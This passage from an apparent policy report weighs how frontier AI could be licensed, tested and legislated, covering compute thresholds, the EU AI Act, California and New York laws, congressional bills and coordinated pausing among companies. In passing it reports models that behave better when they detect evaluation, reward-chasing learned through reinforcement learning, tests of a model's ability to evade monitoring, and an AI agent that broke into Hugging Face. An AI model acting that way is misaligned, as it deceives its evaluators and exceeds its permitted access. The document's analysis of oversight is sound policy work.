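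Amodei's design also stops short of a model that a company uses only internally. Salvador counts secret internal use among the hardest problems for any licensing regime, along with the possibility that a company might get one model approved and deploy another. An airline would struggle to hide an uncertified jet, but a developer can run an unlicensed model in its own data centre, and its best model may be there anyway. (The legislation Amodei outlined in November would reach internal uses.)

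### Staff and legal power

A licensing agency can refuse a licence before anyone is hurt, so enforcement doesn't depend on a victim, lawyer or jury. Taxpayers and applicants bear the cost of enforcement instead of injured people. But if the agency can't do its job, nobody else can refuse the licence.

Ball doubts that Congress would pay for a good licensing agency. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties have supported the controls since 2022, yet the bureau lacked the money to enforce them properly, relied on outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut in 2025. But he concedes that the American and British governments managed to hire good people for their AI safety institutes. The licensing agency could also charge applicants, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies, though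 it would then depend on the industry for part of its budget.

A licensing regime would also need a new statute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports approval regulation but concludes that no existing American agency has the authority to license frontier models. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case about power plants, the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Whether to license AI is plainly such a question. The Defense Production Act, on which President Biden based his 2023 executive order on AI, is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market.

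Yet the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. So the executive branch can evidently stop a release without a licensing statute, at least if the developer goes along. This keeps the adoption cost very low. But developers can't prepare for a test they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether the government has blocked a dangerous model or punished a company it dislikes. A developer that sued would have a decent argument because, as Mark and Scher explain, courts expect agencies to give reasons and apply their criteria consistently.

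### Evaluators inside the companies

An agency also needs access to information inside AI companies, which have begun to share some without a law requiring it. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. People who saw only released models could easily have missed this acceleration.

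Anthropic redacted a lot of the report. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said that the missing material included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders to take METR's word for the most important part. A regulator with a legal right to the data could read it without publishing it.

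That investigation was separate from the work of the newer embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, the safety lab Apollo Research, and two groups that study how models work, Transluce and Goodfire. Each of the four organizations has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

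These evaluators can find a problem and usually make it public, but they can't stop a release. For example, METR's Ajeya Cotra read the November report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, but only Anthropic could apply the policy. Five days after the report appeared, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where the company stood, so it's hard to know how much METR's work affected the decision.

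A statute could make this arrangement much stronger by guaranteeing the evaluators' access and requiring that their full reports go to an agency that could act on them. Amodei's June proposal for authorised private evaluators would do something like this.

### Revoking a licence and appealing

Suppose an agency discovers that a licensed model helps users break into hospital networks and wants to revoke the licence. The developer may have spent billions of dollars on the model, and the US Constitution doesn't let the government take away something of value without due process. Mark and Scher explain that courts weigh three things: how much the developer stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake that a better one would avoid, and how much the extra steps would harm the government's interest.

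The closest precedent cited is *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a US Supreme Court case about driving licences. Georgia used to suspend the licence of any uninsured driver who had an accident and couldn't put up money for possible damages, without first considering whether the driver might be to blame. The Court ruled that the state had to hold a hearing on that question before suspending the licence. An AI developer could likewise expect a hearing before it lost its licence.

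The Court has made an exception for emergencies, letting officials seize diseased food first and hear the owner's objections later. Mark and Scher expect it to treat an imminently dangerous model the same way. They are probably right where the danger is obvious. But an agency acting before any harm will often have a disputed test result as its evidence, which would make skipping the hearing harder to justify.

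The developer's rights also depend on what the licence promised. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university declined to renew a lecturer's one-year contract, and the Court held that he was not entitled to a hearing because the contract gave him no claim to a second year. Mark and Scher therefore suggest that AI licences should expire unless renewed. Salvador thinks regular renewal is unnecessary because new models replace old ones so quickly. But that quick replacement also means an expiry date would burden developers little, and the agency could more easily withdraw approval of an old model.

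A developer refused a licence could appeal to a court. It might argue that the refusal restricts free speech, since American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects software. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. To be safe, they recommend that the law set clear standards, require prompt decisions, allow judges to review them and make the government justify each refusal.

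This last requirement is hard to reconcile with approval regulation, in which the developer is supposed to prove that its model is safe. An agency can satisfy both if its standards are so clear that failing one is enough to justify refusing a license. If the standards are vague, a developer with good lawyers has a fair chance of winning on appeal, however worried the agency's experts are.

### Compute thresholds

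Regulators can't examine every AI model, so both designs pick out the important ones by the amount of computing power used to train them. A developer can estimate this amount before training starts, and an inspector can check it. When Salvador proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024, no existing model exceeded it, but he expected the largest future ones to do so.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many had used far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. A licensing law with Salvador's threshold would have allowed their release without any tests, unless the agency had used its discretion to review them.

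No law in the table below requires a licence, but each shows where legislators have drawn the line.

| Rule | Operations used in training | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (since revoked) | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test for it and reduce it |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Published safety plans and incident reports |

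Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. Ball put gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400 per cent a year. If developers can reach the same capability with a fifth of the computing each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 2 × 10^25 in a year and 4 × 10^24 in two, which is below every threshold in the table. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about 17 months of progress. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, so more small companies can afford to train models above the threshold, which can then cover models nowhere near the frontier while missing capable ones that were trained more efficiently.

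Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that relying on the higher figure alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. He also expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes it trains models more efficiently.

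More efficient training also makes cheating easier. Salvador was not very worried about secret training runs, since few data centres could handle one and the cost would be hard to hide. But a run a tenth of the size is easier to hide, or to split among several cloud providers. Salvador would require those providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different metric, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first long stage of training. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR researcher says that pretraining loss is a better measure than computing power because it reflects gains in efficiency.

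In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as coding, so a limit based on loss would miss those gains. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 versus 0.902), yet it scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have caught GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. It could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways nobody intended.

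Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including tests of the finished model's capabilities and of its ability to evade monitoring. These tests are better indicators of danger, but they can't be used to decide who needs permission to train a model, because they are run after training. A sensible law might use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must report their plans, and capability tests to decide which models need a licence for release.

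In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. Ball notes that companies now update their models almost weekly, so it's increasingly unclear what counts as a new one. Supervising the whole company would cover all of its models, including those it uses only internally. Like a compute threshold, this approach would miss a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

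### Regulators who know less than the companies

Choosing the right models to regulate helps little if the agency can't judge them. Ball argues that officials in complicated technical fields find it hard not to defer to the companies they regulate, even without corruption.

Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators learned the full story in 2015 from an employee who defied his supervisors. AI models can also behave better in tests than in normal use, even if no engineer intends to cheat. Kaplan warns that models are getting better at detecting when they are being evaluated, which makes good test results harder to interpret.

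The FAA has also been misled. Salvador praises its record of two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to the time he wrote. He also describes how Boeing persuaded the agency to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. Two of those aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, but the American figure doesn't include these deaths because the crashes were in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

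Salvador's remedies are the agency's full access to the model, the secret sample of repeated tests, and better legal protection for whistleblowers. These make it riskier to fake a result, but they don't help if nobody knows which test to run. The Institute for Security and Technology made this point about OpenAI's federal framework, which relies on tests for severe risks, measures of loss of control, and certified assessors. None of these exist yet, and they will take years to develop. A licensing agency would need them more urgently, because it would have to grant or refuse a license.

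Defenders of licensing can fairly answer that courts have the same problem. A jury also depends on experts, and it can't order a new experiment. Licensing at least gives companies a reason to invent better tests, since they can't sell a model until they have shown that it meets the requirements. Under a liability regime, a company may prefer not to learn what risks its model poses.

### Who would influence the agency

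Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's June proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its own dominance. The suspicion is natural because a large company can spread the cost of a licence over far more sales than a small one can.

Ball takes seriously the risk that the industry will capture its regulator, but notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. He worries at least as much about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose work AI may replace. A central agency would give them one place to lobby. They might ask it, for example, to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks elected politicians should settle such conflicts openly.

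Under Amodei's design, the agency could refuse a model only over four dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so lawyers who dislike AI contracts could not use it to block a model. Salvador's broader list of requirements would be easier to stretch to cover such objections. Salvador thinks the burden on small developers is manageable, and a threshold that exempts most of them helps. As computing gets cheaper, though, more of them will cross that threshold, and the burden will become harder to manage.

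Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism. Mark and Scher's legal analysis suggests that a developer could sue for unequal treatment if the government singled it out without a rational reason. The Supreme Court allowed such a suit by an Illinois homeowner whose village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land in return for a water connection, when it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The developer would still have to win in court while its rivals were selling their models.

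### Whether an agency could keep up

Ball's other objection is that government agencies are usually slow to adopt new technology, and he thinks it would take AI to regulate AI. This is one reason he prefers private certifiers, several of which could compete.

Mark and Scher, who support licensing, provide the best evidence that federal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Before an agency can issue an important new rule, the White House may take 90 days to review the draft. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House may take another 90 days to review the final text. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule or answer the comments. If the agency wants to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions, it needs separate approval, which can take 208 days to prepare and another 60 to obtain. By then, developers may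 have moved on to a different kind of model.

An agency can avoid some of this by keeping its rules general and putting the details into the requirements for each model. The FAA added 32 conditions for the A380 without rewriting aviation law. Agencies can also skip public comment when they have good cause, and a 2012 government survey found that they issued about a third of federal rules without advance notice. However, courts interpret the good-cause exception narrowly, and one judge blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because officials had used the exception improperly.

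Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from most of these procedures. The exemption would let the agency act much faster, but the procedures give outsiders a chance to catch a bad rule or a favour to one company before it takes effect. A legislator who fears an arbitrary regulator would have good reason to vote against the exemption, and perhaps against the whole bill.

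## What it has taken to pass AI safety laws

Legislators have voted on several sets of rules for frontier models, so there is some evidence of what it takes to pass them. By 4 December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had each adopted rules, none of which requires a licence. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, and the US Congress had passed nothing comparable.

### Five years in the European Union

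The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal regulated AI by use, with strict duties for risky uses such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU then "scrambled" to change the text.

The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote, both had to agree on the new rules. In June 2023 Parliament asked for every developer of a general-purpose model to be required to identify and reduce the model's foreseeable risks. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising domestic developer to protect.

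The Council's voting rule gave France, Germany and Italy a lot of leverage. A law like this one needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four governments can block it if they represent more than 35 per cent. The three countries have nearly half the population between them, so they needed only one more government to block the law.

The negotiators settled in December 2023, and Parliament gave up risk management for all but the largest models. Most developers of general-purpose models only have to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

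The Act left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code, and from September 2024 nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on drafts. It was due on 2 May 2025 and came out ten weeks late, on 10 July. That delay is modest for a group that size, probably because no participant could veto the text. Signing was also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show its compliance another way.

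The duties began in August 2025. On 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for risky uses by up to 16 months, but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

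People injured by a model can complain to the authorities but can't claim compensation under the Act. In 2025, the Commission withdrew the directive that would have made compensation claims easier.

Whether the Act changes models sold outside the EU is disputed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra paperwork only to its European customers. The opposing view is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and separate versions for each market would cost too much. This view is more convincing for safety training than for disclosure. If it's right, the EU's long negotiation also protected people in countries that took no part in it.

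### California's two attempts and New York's one

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in California. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Myrow explained in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* that the state's attorney general could have sued developers if people used their technology to cause harm. The bill did not give victims the same right.

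That August, Wiener gave up a new state agency to oversee developers, criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety, and much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The concessions didn't satisfy the critics. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told Myrow that companies providing a general-purpose technology could hardly know what the bill required of them. Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk defended it.

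Both chambers passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Two-thirds of each chamber could have overridden him, but California's legislature has not overridden a governor for more than forty years, so in practice a governor's veto is final.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Wiener dropped a requirement for outside audits before the bill passed. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 lets employees sue a company that punishes them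 for reporting a danger, but it doesn't give people injured by a model a right to sue.

SB 53 did little to address the complaint in Newsom's veto message. It too leaves out small models, because it uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The main change was to developers' duties. A court applying SB 1047 might have had to decide whether a developer's precautions were reasonable, whereas a court applying SB 53 mainly has to decide whether the developer published a plan and kept to it. This partly answers Ng's objection, because a developer knows what its own plan says. It also lets people who disagree about the size of the risk support the same law. However, a developer can comply by writing an undemanding plan.

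New York's RAISE Act became milder after the legislature passed it. The version that passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards, and Governor Kathy Hochul did so in December. Her amendments removed the bar on release, brought the text much closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*.

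| Rules | Proposed | Outcome | Main concession | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 (without these rules) | Adopted 2024, enforceable from August 2026 | Risk duties only for the largest models | European Commission |
| SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | New state agency | Attorney general |
| SB 53 | Early 2025 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | Outside audits | Attorney general |
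| RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | Bar on releasing dangerous models | Attorney general |

A victim could still bring an ordinary negligence suit and cite a breach of one of these laws as evidence. The reports these laws require may help, but not always. Schwab and colleagues discuss a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act, which found that neither law requires companies to report near misses or clusters of small related incidents. Victims are also least likely to sue in these cases.

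Newsom has since moved towards SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November he released recommendations under which the state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Independent testers would check models during training as well as before release, and the state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its successors. He had already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models. The shutdown power would go further than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down their models but gave the state no general power to order a shutdown. But the recommendations aren't law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to agree to them too.

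### Three proposals in Congress

On 4 June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered subjects ranging from safety rules for frontier models to teacher training. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it. The sponsors split it into separate bills. Eleven of these, on less contentious subjects, had cleared the Science Committee by the end of July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

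The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among five cosponsors. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits, and larger companies would have heavier duties (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) puts the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would fall below that threshold, although a company that has trained even one model above it would count as a frontier developer.

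Trahan outlined a stronger version in November, and two more proposals followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
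| Stage on 4 December | Under revision | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control | Blocking a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before any advanced model's release | Binding standards, and power to block a release |

MONITOR is the only full licensing regime of the three. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law, which could make it easier for some Republicans to accept. It would also give developers a published procedure in place of the administration's unspecified criteria.

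The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, and would require the most work from both regulators and courts. It covers models that a company uses only internally, which many licensing proposals miss, and it would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve or require meaningful human oversight of its research. Together these powers could stop fully automated AI research. The draft also makes developers liable when their models do unintended things that hurt third parties, much as Rhode Island's SB 358 would have done. Violations would bring civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

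Its weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. By then, at the fivefold yearly gain in efficiency that Ball's figure implies, a developer could reach the same capability with about an eleventh of the computing power. FRONTIER and MONITOR couldn't work immediately either, because both rely on independent evaluators whom a new regulator would first have to recognise.

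A narrower bill shows how hard it is to write a law that covers the most recent incident. After OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that a company offers to others. It might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

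### One senator's objection

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent. This procedure skips committee review, debate and a recorded vote, but any senator can stop it by objecting. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill that was stopped, under which an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would have set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible and had not met a member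 of either party who thought Congress should do nothing.

Cruz also said he was worried about AI safety, but he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much power. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He was working on a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. People interviewed for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) thought only that bill had a chance of passing before 2027.

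Cruz's objection shows why agreeing that something must be done achieves so little under a unanimity rule. Everyone in the exchange wanted a law, but each side could still prefer no law that day to the other side's version. Warner could still seek an ordinary vote after the objection, but he would need far more time and probably 60 senators to end debate. Cruz's chairmanship gave him more lasting power than his objection did, because a chairman largely decides which bills his committee considers.

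He will lose the chair in January because Democrats won both chambers in November. They will have majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
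|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a presidential veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a presidential veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Four Republican senators look persuadable. Josh Hawley, for example, wants mandatory testing before release. The last two rows matter because President Trump prefers to let the companies regulate themselves, as in the voluntary accord he signed with them on the day Cruz objected. If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need 42 Republicans instead of four. His consent is therefore far more valuable than anyone else's to those drafting a bill, and he can ask for a lot in return.

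### The fight over preemption

In return, opponents of state regulation have mainly asked for a federal rule that preempts state AI laws. Such a rule would give developers one set of requirements instead of fifty. It would also block state legislation, which is how safety rules have passed in the United States. A state law needs only the approval of that state's legislature and governor.

Proposals in Congress to block state AI laws have narrowed considerably. In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 (Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*). Cruz promised to revive it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The June 2026 draft proposed a three-year ban that covered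 only laws about how developers build models, leaving states free to regulate how people use them.

Many of the people whose support the draft needed still objected to its preemption clause. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen among the clause's critics, while two technology trade groups backed the draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but argues that the preemption clause makes it worse than nothing. That judgement depends on how good the displaced state laws would have been. If California adopts Newsom's November recommendations, a weak federal law that displaced them would be a bad trade, but federal audits might justify preemption if the states only require companies to publish plans.

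FRONTIER, as introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. SAFE and MONITOR would also leave stronger state laws in place. This made the bills easier for Democrats to support, but Obernolte, who wrote the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not signed on to the new version.

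Views on federal preemption of state AI laws don't divide neatly by party. Maloy, the Republican behind SAFE, says she wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards, and Republican senators joined in the 99–1 vote. Lieu, a Democrat, accepts some preemption once Congress has set a reasonable standard. (California's SB 53 similarly overrides new local rules on catastrophic AI risk.) Cruz still wants federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would combine a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had still not agreed on preemption.

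State laws probably improve the chances of federal bills, because each new one gives developers another set of rules to follow and so another reason to accept a national standard. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent audits from 2028. A policy director quoted by AP thinks this pressure has made a deal in the next Congress more likely. But the pressure works partly because companies hope a federal law will preempt state laws. Under a federal floor, they would have to follow any stricter state rules as well as the federal ones.

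### Reading a short record

The number of parties involved is a poor guide to whether a law passes. The EU adopted the AI Act after negotiations among 27 governments and the European Parliament. A majority of those governments could outvote one that objected, unless it found enough allies to block the law. In California, Governor Newsom alone stopped SB 1047 with a veto that the legislature had no realistic chance of overriding.

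The content of the rules seems to matter more. In California and New York, the governors accepted duties to publish and report after rejecting a bar on releasing dangerous models. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 come closest to an experiment, since they had the same author and governor and were only a year apart. The comparison is imperfect because by 2025 Newsom had his experts' report, and Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, had endorsed SB 53. He might have rejected SB 53 too if it had reached him in 2024.

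Other countries have also mostly avoided binding duties on developers. Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues examined, sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Yet only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and only the EU required model developers to evaluate their models. The sample leaves out the United States and China, and none of the twenty hosts a frontier developer. Their governments may therefore have decided they had little leverage over companies abroad, whatever they thought of the rules.

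All the laws that passed also predate the escapes and break-ins of 2026. In a September poll reported by AP, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and politicians who once resisted strict rules now propose them. AI safety laws may well have become easier to pass since Newsom's veto. Nobody can yet say how much easier, because no legislature has passed a licensing law for frontier models, and SB 53 and RAISE only show how hard it was to pass much milder rules.

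## Pauses agreed among companies

AI companies don't need a legislature's permission to stop work. Any of them can delay a training run at any time, and the only adoption cost is making the decision. Its rivals will carry on, however, and several companies could lower this non-participation cost by agreeing to stop together. But if the others won't pause without a particular company, that company becomes a veto holder, and American competition law may forbid the agreement.

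### Two companies deciding whether to pause

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between pausing and continuing to race. The table lists invented payoffs, with A's first, that combine profit with the benefit of avoiding a disaster.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause, worth 3 to each, to a race worth 1 to each. But if B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each.

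Now suppose the two companies sign an agreement under which a company that breaks the pause loses 2. A company that races while the other pauses then gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it gets if both pause, so neither company gains by breaking the agreement.

This result assumes that somebody catches every breach. If inspectors catch a breach with probability q, the average payoff from racing is 4 − 2q, and pausing is better only if q is above one half. If they would catch only one breach in five, the penalty would have to exceed 5, which is more than the payoff of 4 from cheating undetected. If inspectors discover a secret training run a year late, the company that cheated may be so far ahead that the penalty no longer outweighs its gain.

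Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, give a general version of this reasoning. A company should cooperate if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is the chance that the other company cooperates. The company's payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it alone defects, and d if both defect.

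Without a penalty, the numbers in the table make this condition 3p > 3p + 1, which is false for every p. Trust doesn't help, because even a company certain that its rival will pause does better by racing. If the penalty of 2 applies only when the rival kept the agreement, trust matters. The condition becomes 3p > p + 1, so each company should pause if it thinks the other will probably pause. Both may still race, since neither wants to be the only one to pause. If the penalty also applies when both cheat, each company does better by pausing whatever the other does.

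Askell and colleagues conclude that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, when they gain more by cooperating together, and when each has less to lose by cooperating alone. Cooperation is also more likely when they gain less from cheating, or when a race in which everyone cheats would be worse for all of them. Liability and regulation both reduce the gain from cheating, while a close race increases it. Amodei says that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

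Cooperation is easier when companies face the same choice repeatedly, because they can punish a cheat next time. But if AI progress is very fast, one breach might decide the race. Companies may also disagree about what counts as a breach. Askell and colleagues mostly treat cooperation as investing enough in safety, and "enough" is hard to define. A breach of a pause is somewhat easier to identify, because a training run has either started or not, though a company could still describe a large run as a few small experiments.

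### How coordinated pausing would work

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
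3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose a test finds that one company's model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. That company stops work on the model, and under their agreement four rivals stop work on similar models. If the company paused alone, it would lose ground to all four. Under the agreement it loses much less, so it has less reason to avoid testing. Liability gives a company more reason to avoid testing when it fears that its own research will be shown to a jury.

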